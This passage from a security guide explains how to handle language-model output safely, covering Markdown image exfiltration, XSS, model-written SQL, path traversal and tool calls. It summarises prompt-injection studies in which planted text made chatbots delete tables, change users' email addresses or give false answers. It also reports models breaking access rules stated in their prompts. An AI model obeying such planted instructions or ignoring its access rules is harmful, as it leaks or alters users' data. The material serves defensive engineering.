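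According to the developer Simon Willison in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, a chat page has this vulnerability if it handles private data, is exposed to untrusted text and displays Markdown images. GitHub fixed its coding assistant by refusing images from untrusted domains, and Willison names five earlier products with the same fault, including ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM. Developers can easily overlook image restrictions. In December 2025, the security researcher veganmosfet (2025) found that pages made with Dify, a tool for building AI applications, displayed images from any domain and had no content security policy restricting them by default.

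A list of trusted hosts can fail if it includes one that an attacker can use. Willison reports that the writing service Writer.com had a policy that restricted images but allowed every address under `cloudfront.net`, a hosting service that outsiders can also use, so an attacker could put the receiving server there. He also found that the default list for the browser tool in Google's Antigravity, a coding program, included a site made for recording incoming requests. Even a careful list can fail if a trusted site forwards visitors elsewhere.

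Developers have several stricter options:

- Switch off images in the Markdown converter, which ainoya, a developer's blog, calls the most straightforward approach.
- Fetch each picture through the application's own server, from listed hosts only, after removing everything from the question mark onwards. Archestra's *Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags* recommends this, and the two parts belong together, because data can also hide in the rest of an address.
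- Show the user the full address and ask before loading the picture, as the security firm PromptArmor suggests. This depends on the user noticing what the address contains.

An easier choice for the keyboard shop is to have its assistant return a product number and have the shop's code look up the picture's address, so the model never writes an address.

A general-purpose assistant can't be limited to a fixed list of sites, because users want it to open pages across the whole web. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that relies on a crawler, which has no access to users' conversations and records addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT may fetch an address automatically if it exactly matches one on record, since an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain that user's secrets. Otherwise the agent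 tries another site or the user sees a warning. The check covers only leaks through the address itself, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it makes the page's contents trustworthy. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security blog Embrace The Red, which had reported earlier leaks, judges that attacks have become more complex but the problem is not solved.

A link normally loads only when someone clicks it, but chat services such as Slack and Discord fetch any link in a message to show a preview. A link can therefore leak data in the same way as an image (Willison, 2024, *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*), so the same reply may need a stricter link policy in Slack than on the shop's own page. A program that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its messages.

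### Safe markup and false words

A link can also mislead the reader about where it goes. In `[keyboards.example](https://other.example)`, the customer sees `keyboards.example`, but clicking the link opens `other.example`. The sanitiser keeps the link because its markup is harmless, and the scheme check passes it because it uses `https`. A host check can reject it, or the page can display the real host beside the link.

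Encoding and sanitising do not check whether an ordinary sentence is true. A fraudulent reply that tells a customer to ring a certain number because their account is locked may contain only letters, digits and spaces, so the encoder leaves it unchanged and the browser displays it. The same happens with an honest mistake, such as a promise that 400 is on its way to a customer who paid 40. OWASP's 2025 entry treats output handling as a separate matter from excessive trust in a model's accuracy. A shop can reduce inaccuracy by taking facts from its own records, for instance by having the page print the refund from the payment system instead of from the model's sentence, but the rest of the reply is still only as reliable as the model.

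### Safe defaults and careful developers

These rules work only if developers apply the right one every time. *Trusted Types* (Kotowicz, 2021) counts around 60 browser functions and properties that can cause a string to run as code, and a large application may use them in thousands of places. CISA and the FBI advise making the safe method the default rather than relying on developers to be careful.

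Some template engines, such as Go's, automatically encode each value for the context in which it appears. Angular, a popular framework for building web pages, treats every value as untrusted and automatically sanitises any that a template inserts as HTML. Such frameworks also let developers turn this protection off. In React they can do so with `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, which a developer who wants formatted Markdown on the page is quite likely to use.

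Google went further and banned the risky functions. From early 2018, its compilers rejected JavaScript that passed plain strings to them, and developers had to use replacements that accept only values from approved builders. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1% of the company's more than a million JavaScript files had an exemption. Wang and colleagues followed one busy product through the change. Outsiders reported ten XSS faults in its browser code in the year before conversion, two during the year of conversion, and one in the year after. These are small numbers from one team that was keen to take part, and Wang and colleagues call the evidence observational. Across the company, however, XSS made up a falling share of serious reports, and a growing share of the remaining XSS came from old code that didn't use the new functions. Both trends are what one would expect if the ban was working.

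Trusted Types move this check into the browser. When a page turns the feature on, `innerHTML` and similar sinks raise an error if given a plain string. They accept only a special value that the code gets from a function called a policy, which might run a sanitiser. The browser also blocks `javascript:` links unless a policy allows them. A reviewer can then concentrate on a few policies instead of every place that inserts text. But the browser doesn't check whether a policy is safe. *Adopting Trusted Types in Production Web Frameworks to Prevent DOM-Based Cross-Site Scripting* (Wang, Guðmundsson and Kotowicz) points out that a developer could write a policy that approves every string, which would stop the errors without adding any protection.

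By mid-2021 Google had moved 130 services to Trusted Types and had seen no XSS in their browser code, according to Kotowicz. Kotowicz also estimated that Trusted Types would have prevented at least 61% of the confirmed faults that Google's code-scanning tools had missed. The others included bugs in the sanitisers. In *Safe Coding*, Kern (2025) reports that hundreds of applications on Google's hardened frameworks together averaged less than one XSS report a year. Google Photos, built on these frameworks from the start, has never had one.

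These results come from Google's own records, and some faults may have gone unreported, although the company pays outsiders to find them. The results also don't show which measure helped most, because Google's *Secure by Design* lists context-aware templates, compiler checks, a strict content security policy and Trusted Types as parts of the same frameworks. Other companies may find the change harder, since Google keeps most of its code in one place and requires a review of every change. Still, a fall to almost nothing across hundreds of applications is strong evidence for the combination, and Kern reports that the older approach of training developers and fixing bugs as they appeared had not been enough.

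None of this evidence concerns chatbots specifically. Browsers treat a string the same way whoever wrote it, so the guarantee also holds for model output, but the fault rates may differ. Many ordinary pages can stop inserting HTML from strings, but a chat page that displays Markdown often has to keep doing it. It therefore depends more on its sanitiser, whose correctness Trusted Types can't check.

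Few sites have adopted Trusted Types. All the major browser engines have supported it only since February 2026, according to web.dev's *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest* (2026). In June, Report URI's *Ten years of web security* (2026) found it required in 318 of 170,057 content security policies, or 0.2%. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes early work to make adoption easier through a built-in sanitising policy tied to Trusted Types, so that the browser would supply the sanitiser.

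## SQL: bound parameters, and queries the model writes itself

Parameterisation sends a database the command and its values separately, so the code doesn't have to encode the values as it does for a web page. This is usually done with a prepared statement, which works when a programmer has written the command. Some applications have the model write the SQL instead, and those need other controls.

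### How a prepared statement works

PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can run a command in two ways, according to PostgreSQL's *Overview* of its communication protocol. In the simpler way, the application sends one string, and the database parses and runs it at once. Any customer's text is already part of the command by then. The other way takes three steps:

1. The application sends the command with a placeholder for each value, such as `SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname=$1 AND cardtype=$2`. The database parses this text and builds the tree, in which `$1` and `$2` each fill one position. The result is the prepared statement.
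2. The application sends the values, and the database binds each one to its placeholder.
3. The database runs the statement and returns the rows.

The database has finished parsing the command before it uses any value. It also finds the end of a value by counting bytes, because the message includes the length, so an apostrophe marks nothing. Here are three values, first joined into the command as text and then bound:

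| Value | Joined into the command | Bound to a placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| `O'Brien` as a name | The text ends after the O, and the database reports an error | The database looks for a customer called O'Brien |
| `2 OR 1=1` as a card type | The condition is true for every row, and the database returns every card number | The database expects a whole number and rejects the value |
| `tom' or '1'='1` as a user name | The database returns all of tom's cards and everyone else's cards of the chosen type | The database looks for a user whose name is that entire string |

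This protection works only if the values travel separately from the command. Some drivers, the libraries that connect a program to a database, only imitate prepared statements by escaping the values, inserting them into the command and sending the whole string. *SQL Injection and Prepared Statements* gives some configurations of PHP's PDO library as an example and recommends switching the imitation off. Binding also protects only the query it is used in. If a monthly report later reads O'Brien's name from the database and joins it into a new command, the apostrophe causes the same error again.

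Binding does not check whether a value is the right one. Suppose the shop's query finds an order by its number, and the model supplies 7716 instead of 7715. The query runs as the programmer intended and returns a stranger's order. Adding a second placeholder, as in `WHERE id=$1 AND customer_id=$2`, prevents this. The model supplies the order number, but the shop's code takes the customer number from the login, so a wrong order number can't reveal anyone else's order.

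### Table names, column names and sort order

A placeholder can't stand for a table name, a column name or a sort direction, because the database needs these to build the tree. If a programmer writes `FROM $1`, PostgreSQL reports a syntax error. `ORDER BY $1` is more misleading, because the database accepts it. Binding `paid` then sorts the orders by the text "paid", which is the same for every row, so the sort does nothing.

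The usual remedy is a lookup table in the application's code:

```
sort_options = {
    "newest":   "ordered_on DESC",
    "cheapest": "paid ASC",
}
order_by = sort_options[choice]
```

The model returns a word such as "newest", and the code uses it only to select SQL that a programmer wrote. A word with no matching SQL causes an error. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends the same approach for table names. For a sort direction, it suggests converting the input to a true-or-false value that selects `ASC` or `DESC`. OWASP also considers a program that lets outside text choose its tables badly designed and worth rewriting.

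### Who writes the query

In one design, programmers write the queries, and the model only picks one and supplies the values. The shop's assistant might have a dozen queries, such as one that finds an order and another that lists recent purchases. Binding the values as parameters then prevents SQL injection, whichever model the shop uses. *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) puts this design first in its advice to developers.

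Its drawback is that the assistant can answer only the questions somebody foresaw. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that developers would have to predict all the data that future tasks might need. That is feasible for a shop whose customers mostly want to track a parcel, but much harder for a company whose analysts ask something new every day.

Many applications use text-to-SQL, in which the model receives a question and a description of the tables and writes the whole query. Bound parameters then have no fixed query structure to protect. The model can write `DROP TABLE customers`, a valid command with no values to bind. For the same reason, Pedro and colleagues found that traditional tools for cleaning SQL couldn't flag these attacks. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) lists parameterised queries, read-only execution and output validation among its countermeasures. When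 the model writes the command, protection depends mainly on the last two.

Developers can also choose a middle option, in which the model fills in a form with a table, columns and conditions. Ordinary code then builds the query, using lookup tables for the table and column names and placeholders for the values. This allows far more questions than a dozen fixed queries, but only those that fit the form.

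### Controls on a query the model wrote

Suppose the keyboard shop lets customers ask anything about their purchases and has the model write the SQL. O'Brien asks for the total spent this year. The model might write any of these:

```
SELECT sum(paid) FROM orders WHERE ordered_on >= '2026-01-01'

SELECT name, email FROM customers

UPDATE orders SET paid = 400 WHERE id = 7715
```

The sum query adds up every customer's payments because the model left out the condition on the customer by mistake. The list of emails and the update could both result from a planted instruction. The update would also defeat the shop's value check on refunds, because that check compares the refund with the recorded payment. Once the recorded payment is changed to 400, a refund of 400 passes.

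The shop can give the assistant its own read-only database account. The database then refuses the update, whatever led the model to write it. The rest of the application keeps a separate connection with the rights it needs. A read-only account does not address the emails or the sum.

A view is a saved query that other queries can read as if it were a table. The shop creates a view called `my_orders`, with the order number, item, payment and date, and gives the account no access to the customers table, so the email query now fails. PostgreSQL can also grant access to individual columns, which has a similar effect.

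The sum still covers every customer because the account can read every row. A row-level security policy adds a condition that the database checks on each row before it applies the query's own conditions, as PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains. The shop's policy requires the row's customer number to match that of the logged-in customer. When O'Brien is logged in, the model's query now returns only O'Brien's total, even though it still has no customer filter.

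Row-level security is easy to set up wrongly. Superusers bypass the policies, and the table's owner normally does too. A view reads its tables with its owner's rights by default, so a `my_orders` view that belongs to the table's owner would return everyone's orders again. PostgreSQL has an option that makes a view use the caller's rights instead. The database also needs a way to identify the customer behind each query. PostgreSQL's examples compare each row with the name of the database account, but many web applications use one account for all their users. The shop would have to create an account for each customer, or have its code record the customer number in the database session before each query.

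Policies also hide rows without warning. That is fine for O'Brien, but a regional manager who asks for the company's total sales could get only the region's total and mistake it for the company's.

The application can parse a model-written query before running it and accept only a single `SELECT` on listed tables. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines such a check precisely. Each permission combines a table, a column and an operation. Perm(Q) is the set of permissions that query Q needs, Π is the set that the user's role has, and the query passes when Perm(Q) ⊆ Π. A sum over `my_orders` needs permission to read only `paid` and `ordered_on`. This test can't detect the missing filter, because its permissions don't specify rows.

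The check also needs a list of permitted functions, because a `SELECT` can call functions that change data or session settings, including the customer number that a row policy may depend on. The application's parser may also read an unusual query differently from the database. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) mentions recorded faults in which supposedly read-only SQL tools were not read-only. The parser should therefore back up the account's restricted rights rather than replace them.

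**Limits on time and rows.** A permitted query can still overload the database. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to compare every customer with every similar customer in a table of 30 million. An application can ask PostgreSQL for a limited number of rows, which keeps a huge result out of the model's prompt. But a sum may read millions of rows to return one, so the application also needs a time limit to restrict the work. The paper also describes assistants that keep running queries that each take little work, so the whole conversation needs a limit as well.

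With all five controls in place, the model can still give O'Brien a wrong total, for example by writing a permitted, harmless query that counts last year's orders.

### The prompt-to-SQL study

Pedro and colleagues tested text-to-SQL chatbots first without such controls and then with some of them. They built a job-listings site whose chatbot used an account that could read and change every table. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 through LangChain, a popular library for building applications around language models. One version could run a single query per question, and another, the agent, could run several. They repeated each attack 20 times.

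Three of the seven attacks used LangChain's standard prompt, which contained no security rules. The chatbot complied every time a user asked it to delete a table, change a record or list everyone's details, and the last two requests could be made in plain English.

The next two attacks tested rules written into the prompt. One rule was never to change data, and the other was to return only the current user's records. The rules stopped some simple attempts, but Pedro and colleagues found requests that got past each rule in every trial.

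The remaining two attacks used planted text. The first was the job advertisement that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe, which makes the chatbot answer that there are no jobs. It worked in every trial on the single-query chatbot and in 60% of trials on the agent. The second made the agent replace someone's email address, which could let the attacker take over the account, and then answer the user's question as usual. It worked in every trial.

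Pedro and colleagues also tested six more models, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, with the attacks that get past prompt rules or use planted text. Two of the seven models were too unreliable to run the agent. On the other five, every attack worked at least in part. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the email address but then mentioned it in the answer or kept repeating the update. All seven models are now obsolete, so their success rates are only of historical interest. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) reported that the email attack did not work on GPT-4. In the version published in 2025 it did work, which shows that a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

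The published version also covers five open-source applications. Two security analysts attacked local copies, with up to three hours each per application. They succeeded in 22 of the 23 possible combinations of attack and target, counting each application and model separately. A model trained to write attacks succeeded in 11. The sample is small, and Pedro and colleagues chose it mainly by popularity. The analysts could not test prompt rules about whose data the chatbot could read, because none of the five applications had one.

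Two of the applications had limits in their code that ruled out whole types of attack. Dataherald refused any query that would change data, which prevented both the direct changes and the email attack. Na2SQL ran only one query per question, so planted text couldn't trigger a second one.

Pedro and colleagues built four defences as additions to LangChain:

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Added time |
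|---|---|---|
| Query checking: allow only `SELECT` | Deleting tables, changing records, getting past the rule against changes, changing the email address | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Query rewriting: replace a table with only the user's own rows | Listing everyone's details, reading another user's records | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Preloading: put the user's data in the prompt so that no query is necessary | Listing everyone's details, reading another user's records | 0.7 milliseconds in the 2023 version, plus the cost of a longer prompt |
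| A second model that inspects the query's results | The false answer about jobs, changing the email address | About 0.4 seconds in the 2023 version |

In 2023, the researchers tested a read-only account instead of query checking on a bookshop site with two million reviews. It stopped the same four attacks with negligible delay. They left it out of the later software because an administrator has to set it up in the database, outside LangChain.

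The first two defences are deterministic, so their results follow from how they work. A checker that allows only `SELECT` will reject `DROP TABLE` whatever prompt produced it. The result for the second model is less certain. It caught 99.55% of 1,120 planted texts, missing about five, but many of the 1,120 were machine-written variations on the analysts' texts, and none were written to get past this defence. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, but a detector that wrongly flags 2% of harmless results would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. The timing is also unclear, because Pedro and colleagues report about 0.43 seconds per check but a total of 64 seconds for 60 texts, which is just over a second each.

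No check on the query can prevent the false answer about jobs, because the query was ordinary and the problem came from a row it returned. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a stricter option, in which the model writes the query but never receives the rows. Ordinary code runs the query and shows the user the result. Text in the database then can't influence any model, but the model also can't check the result and try another query if the data doesn't answer the question.

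### Tests on newer models

Models from 2025 still broke access rules stated in their prompts, even when nobody was attacking them. Fei and colleagues gave 13 models ordinary questions about 53 databases, along with a list of what the user's role could access. A sales analyst, for example, might be allowed to see sales figures but not employees' departments. A model violated the rules if it wrote a query when it should have refused, or if its query used something outside the role's permissions.

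The violation rate ranged from about 2% to 82%, depending on the model and the set of questions. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6% of cases on the easiest set and 17.8% on the hardest, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 4.9% and 13.3%. Violations became more common as queries combined more tables. Some models applied the rule correctly in their reasoning and then wrote a query that broke it. A language model invented the roles and people reviewed them, so real companies' rules may be easier or harder to follow. Current models may do better, but even at a rate of 1%, ordinary questions would still regularly produce queries that break the rules.

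Fei and colleagues conclude that the database should keep enforcing access. They tested the models because the user still has no answer when the database refuses a query. A model that follows the rules can often find a permitted query or explain at once why it can't help, so better models make the system more useful even when security doesn't depend on them.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) observes that text-to-SQL models generally rely on database permissions to filter their queries later. That works only if someone has set suitable permissions. Wang and colleagues' data-agent study found that in many deployments the assistant uses one shared account that can read far more than most of its users may. The database can't identify the individual user, so a user can request a table that their own account could not open. They ran 3,075 tests on six systems, including commercial ones from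 Databricks and Google, and each system had at least five of the eight weaknesses they looked for. The system that looked safest often failed to connect the task to the database, so the attacks could not reach any data.

Personal permissions don't solve one of the eight weaknesses, which is that a user can combine permitted queries to work out a value they aren't allowed to see. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user may see total tax by region but not any individual's tax. The user asks for the total over all regions, then for the total without the North, where only one taxpayer lives. Both queries are permitted, and subtracting one answer from the other gives that person's exact tax. O'Brien couldn't do this at the keyboard shop, where the row policy limits a customer to their own orders, but an employee with access to totals could. Possible remedies include refusing totals for very small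 groups, limiting the number of related queries and adding a little random noise to the answers. A check on group size has to take earlier queries into account, because each total in the example covers a large group.

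## File paths: canonicalisation and confinement

A well-formed file name can still be dangerous. In the keyboard shop's answer, `../orders/7715.txt` was a valid path, but it led to an order record when the programmer expected a note. This fault is called path traversal. *CWE-22*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as building a path from outside text without preventing that path from leading outside its intended folder. The entry lists the weakness as often prevalent in AI software.

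CERT's *FIO16-J. Canonicalize path names before validating them* points out that the text of a path may reveal little about which file it names. Several paths can lead to one file, and a path can pass through a symbolic link, an entry in a folder that redirects to another path. Which file a path names therefore depends on what is on the disk at that moment, and a general filter can't learn that from the model's output. A type check doesn't help either, because `../orders/7715.txt` is a valid string. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in MCP servers, programs that offer tools to models. The server receives an argument of the correct type from the model and uses it as a path without working out where it leads.

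The easiest solution is not to let the model write paths. CISA and the FBI suggest random identifiers, and MITRE suggests an alternative, a fixed list in which, for example, 1 means `inbox.txt` and 2 means `profile.txt`. The shop could similarly name each note after an order number from its own database. But a coding assistant has to open thousands of files in a programmer's project and create new ones, so its tools must accept paths and find out where each one leads.

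### The order of the steps

Canonicalisation reduces the many ways of writing a path to a single form, which the code can then compare with the permitted folder. Suppose the shop keeps its files like this, and the assistant may open only what is in `notes`:

```
/srv/shop/
├─ notes/
│  ├─ 7715.txt
│  └─ archive  →  /srv/shop/orders   (symbolic link)
├─ notes-private/
│  └─ 7715.txt
└─ orders/
   └─ 7715.txt
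```

The code takes five steps:

1. **Decode the name once.** A web address may write a slash as `%2F`, for example. If the name arrived in that form, the code converts it before doing anything else, and never converts it again.
2. **Join it to the permitted folder,** which gives a full path.
3. **Resolve the path.** The code follows every symbolic link and works out every `..`.
4. **Compare the result with the permitted folder, component by component.** A component is a single folder or file name between slashes.
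5. **Open the resolved path,** not the name that the model wrote.

In Python, steps 2 to 5 take only a few lines:

```
base = os.path.realpath("/srv/shop/notes")
path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(base, name))
if os.path.commonpath([base, path]) != base:
    raise PermissionError("outside the notes folder")
file = open(path)
```

The code also resolves the permitted folder. Without this step, if `/srv/shop` were a link, no resolved path would begin with `base`, and the code would refuse every file.

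### Five names and four faulty checks

Here are five names the model might write:

| Name from the model | Kind | File it leads to | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `7715.txt` | Ordinary file | `/srv/shop/notes/7715.txt` | Open |
| `../orders/7715.txt` | Parent reference | `/srv/shop/orders/7715.txt` | Refuse |
| `/srv/shop/orders/7715.txt` | Absolute path | `/srv/shop/orders/7715.txt` | Refuse |
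| `../notes-private/7715.txt` | Sibling folder | `/srv/shop/notes-private/7715.txt` | Refuse |
| `archive/7715.txt` | Symbolic link | `/srv/shop/orders/7715.txt` | Refuse |

The code above gets all five right. Four common shortcuts open the ordinary file correctly but also let through at least one of the others:

| Faulty check | What it wrongly lets through |
|---|---|
| Delete every `../`, then join | Absolute path, symbolic link |
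| Join, then test whether the text begins with `/srv/shop/notes` | Parent reference, sibling folder, symbolic link |
| Resolve fully, then make the same text comparison | Sibling folder |
| Tidy the path as text, ignoring links, then compare components | Symbolic link |

Deleting `../` from a path doesn't stop absolute paths, which can reach a file without it. Python's `join` function discards everything before an absolute path, according to Python's *os.path*, so the permitted folder disappears from the result. Deletion is also hard to get right. In one MITRE example, the code removes only the first `../` of several, and in another, the characters left after a deletion form a new `../`. Even careful deletion changes where some legitimate paths lead. `drafts/../7715.txt` normally leads to `7715.txt`, but after the deletion it becomes `drafts/7715.txt`.

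**Checking before resolving.** The joined path `/srv/shop/notes/../orders/7715.txt` begins with the permitted folder, so it passes the check. The file system resolves the `..` only when the code opens the file, which turns out to be outside that folder. MITRE's *CWE-180* covers this mistake, with the example of a path that begins with `/safe_dir/` but ends in `..` and resolves to the top of the file system. The code must not decode a name twice for the same reason, since the second decoding could produce a slash after the check. The entry also lists an example that doesn't involve file paths, in which a product looked for angle brackets in a web address before decoding it and so missed the encoded ones.

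Comparing paths as text can let a program reach files outside the permitted folder. For example, `/srv/shop/notes-private` begins with `/srv/shop/notes`, although it is a separate folder. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability* advises adding a slash to the end of the permitted folder before comparing, or using a function that compares whole components. Python's `commonprefix` compares characters, so given `/usr/lib` and `/usr/local/lib` it returns `/usr/l`, which isn't a folder in either path. Larson (2026), in *Deprecate confusing APIs like os.path.commonprefix()*, traces the function back to 1991 and blames it for security faults, even in programs that were trying to prevent them. Python deprecated it in version 3.15. Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, a tool for AI agents, had the same kind of fault, and CleverThis' *fix(security): replace startswith sandbox check with Path.relative_to()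 in validate_path #7558* (2026) corrected a text comparison that let an agent's file tool reach a sibling folder.

Some functions rearrange the text of a path without checking for links. One is Python's `normpath`, which can change the meaning of a path that contains links, according to Python's documentation. In the shop's folders, it shortens `archive/../7715.txt` to `7715.txt`, but Linux follows `archive` to `orders`, goes up one folder from there, and looks for `/srv/shop/7715.txt`. Some official examples of corrected code have this flaw. GitHub's example compares components properly but uses Java's `normalize`, which works only on text, and one of MITRE's examples uses `normpath`. Both would let the shop's `archive` link through.

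### The gap between check and use

Even the correct code can open the wrong file if the file changes after the check. `realpath` returns text, and when the code passes that text to `open`, the operating system looks up every folder in the path again. Suppose the code resolves `7715.txt` and finds an ordinary note. Before the next line runs, another program replaces the note with a link to the order record. The code then opens the path it has just approved and gets the order record. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. CERT describes the gap as inherent in canonicalisation, and repeating the check would only shorten it.

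To exploit the gap, an attacker must be able to change the folder while the code is running. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, notes that few computers now have several users, but that attackers can make such changes in other ways. For example, a program that unpacks a zip file may first create a link from the archive and then write a second file through it. A coding agent that can run commands can also create links. The keyboard shop's assistant can only save text, so checking the path first is enough as long as nothing else untrusted can write to the folder.

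One remedy is to work only in a folder that outsiders can't change. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University describes a test that checks whether the user or the administrator owns the folder and every folder above it, and whether anyone else can write to them. The test starts at the top, because someone who controls a higher folder could replace a lower one after the test had checked it. The test offers little protection against a coding agent whose commands run under the same account as the checking code, since the agent can change anything the account owns.

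### Opening a file relative to a folder

The better remedy is to check the path and open the file in a single operation. Linux has offered this since version 5.6 through the `openat2` function, described in Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*. The program first opens the permitted folder and receives a handle, which still refers to that folder even if someone renames it. It then passes the handle, the model's path and the `RESOLVE_BENEATH` flag to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

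The kernel follows the path component by component and returns an error if any step leads outside the folder. It rejects all four of the shop's bad names. If the path stays inside, the kernel returns a handle to the open file, which the program uses to read or write. Swapping the name for a link afterwards has no effect, because the program no longer uses the name. If someone moves a folder while the kernel is following the path, and the kernel can't confirm that a `..` stayed inside, it returns an error and the program can try again.

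The `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` flag treats the permitted folder as the top of the file system, so an absolute path starts from there instead of causing an error. `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` refuses every symbolic link, but Linux man-pages warns against using it without a specific security reason, because symbolic links are common and a system update may add one to a path that used to work.

A folder handle alone does not confine file access. The older function `openat` takes one but still accepts absolute paths, parent references and links that lead outside the folder, as Go's developers noted when they proposed a safer version for Go. The FreeBSD operating system once had a flag for confinement, but a bug made it effectively insecure. Version 13 replaced it with a flag modelled on Linux's.

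Go's version is `os.Root`, which arrived in Go 1.24 in 2025 and works on several operating systems. The program opens the permitted folder as a root and then opens files through it:

```
root, err := os.OpenRoot("/srv/shop/notes")
file, err := root.Open(name)
```

With `os.Root`, a link that stays inside the root still works, as does `drafts/../7715.txt` if `drafts` exists. Neil suggests that any code that joins a fixed folder to a name from outside should probably use `os.Root` instead. A command-line program that saves its output wherever the user asks is an exception, because that user may choose any folder. Long paths can take much longer to open with `os.Root`. When Go code runs through JavaScript, `os.Root` is still vulnerable to the race because the underlying system has no suitable function.

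`os.Root` has also had faults. On Unix systems it followed certain links out of the folder until a fix in July 2026, according to Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026). Another flaw, announced on the oss-sec mailing list, could change the permissions of an outside file if someone swapped in a link at the right moment. A fix to Go's *os* package closed a race that exposed the size and modification time of outside files, but not their contents. Specialists wrote this library to prevent such escapes, so a company's home-made version is unlikely to do better. Developers can also correct every program that uses the shared library by updating Go and rebuilding.

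Neither interface protects against everything an administrator can set up. On Linux, a bind mount can make a folder from elsewhere appear inside the permitted one. `os.Root` will enter it, and so will `openat2` unless the `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` flag is set. Go's documentation also warns that `os.Root` doesn't block device files, through which programs reach hardware. Neither interface blocks hard links, because a hard link is a second name for the same file and doesn't point to another path that they could refuse to follow.

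### New files, letter case and Windows

A new note's file doesn't exist yet, so Python's `realpath` by default resolves as much of the path as it can and adds the rest unchanged. It does the same after other errors, such as "access denied", so the result may still contain links. The `ALLOW_MISSING` setting, added in Python 3.14, accepts missing files but reports every other error. The shop should also create the note in a mode that fails if the name already exists, so that it can't overwrite an old note. `openat2` and `os.Root` can both apply the same confinement when creating files as when opening them.

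Letter case matters because some file systems treat `Notes` and `notes` as the same folder and others do not. Windows usually ignores case, but Denton points out that this can vary by folder. Python's `normcase` converts a path to lower case on Windows and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, even on a Mac whose file system ignores case.

A difference in letter case usually causes a needless refusal if the code compares a path with one permitted folder, but it can let a forbidden file through if the code blocks a particular name. SEI describes such a fault in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. On file systems that ignore case, a file called `.Git/config` in a downloaded project could overwrite the user's own `.git/config`.

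Windows also has more ways to write a path. It accepts both `/` and `\` as separators, and MITRE lists a text-generation service whose filter did not handle backslashes, which let outsiders delete any file on a Windows machine. The path `\foo` starts at the root of the current drive, yet Go's test for absolute paths returns false for it. `C:\PROGRA~1` can be a short name for `C:\Program Files`. Names such as `NUL` and `COM1` refer to devices instead of files, and Python's function for detecting reserved names only approximates the rules, which change between versions of Windows.

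SEI considers canonical file names on Windows too complex for its coding standard to cover. It recommends avoiding decisions based on file names where possible and relying on the operating system's access controls. The shop could run the assistant's file tool under an account that can write only to `notes`. Like the read-only database account, this limits the damage if the application's check has a bug.

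### Harmful writes inside the permitted folder

Confinement keeps the assistant inside `notes`, but the assistant shouldn't write to every file there. If O'Brien is logged in and the model outputs `7716.txt`, the path passes the confinement check even though the file belongs to another customer. The shop therefore needs a value check on the customer here too, as in its database query.

In a coding project, a file that the assistant is allowed to write can later be run as commands. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a write to a test file in the workspace, which is fine, with one to `.bashrc` in the user's home folder, which probably isn't. A shell runs `.bashrc` when it starts. Confining the assistant to the workspace stops that write, but the workspace may contain a build script that the programmer runs every day, and the assistant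 can still change that. The Git configuration file is also a risk because it can name outside programs for Git to run, so an attacker who can change it may not need to write outside the project.

Developers can make such files read-only for the assistant's account, or require approval before it changes them. If they keep a list of protected files, they should check the resolved path against it and treat letter case as the file system does, or they will repeat Git's mistake. The list can cover build scripts and known configuration files, but the test file in Adam and colleagues' example is also a program, and it runs when somebody tests the project. Protecting every file that might run would leave a coding assistant with little to edit, so developers also have to limit what the code can do when it runs.

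## Commands and tool calls: fixed structure, permitted effects and limited authority

A file tool can only read and write files, but programmers can connect a model to any function, including ones that start programs, fetch web pages or pay out money. Checks on these tools have to cover the form of the call, the effects it can have and the authority it uses.

### How a tool call runs

The application gives the model a list of tools. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that sets out its arguments and their types. To use a tool, the model writes structured text such as this:

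```
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order": 7715, "amount": 400}}
```

An ordinary program inside the application, called an interpreter, reads the text, finds the `refund` function and runs it with those arguments. It adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, sometimes for several rounds, until the model writes a final answer.

Many applications reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which the interpreter sends the call to a separate MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate every input, control access and limit how often a tool runs. *MCP Security Considerations* (Syed, 2026), an individual's draft for an internet standard, warns that servers must treat all arguments as untrusted, because developers often can't rely on the application to have vetted them.

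When a check fails, the specification advises passing the error to the model so it can correct the call and retry. This helps with a badly formatted date, but it also gives a model following a planted instruction several attempts to pass the same check.

### One string or a list of arguments

The keyboard shop prints address labels with a program called `print-label`. Python code can start it in either of these ways:

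```
subprocess.run("print-label " + name, shell=True)
subprocess.run(["print-label", name])
```

The first line inserts the name into a string for a shell to parse. The second passes each list item to the program as one argument, without using a shell.

| Name from the model | One string, through a shell | List of arguments |
|---|---|---|
| `Mary Byrne` | The program receives two arguments | The program receives one argument |
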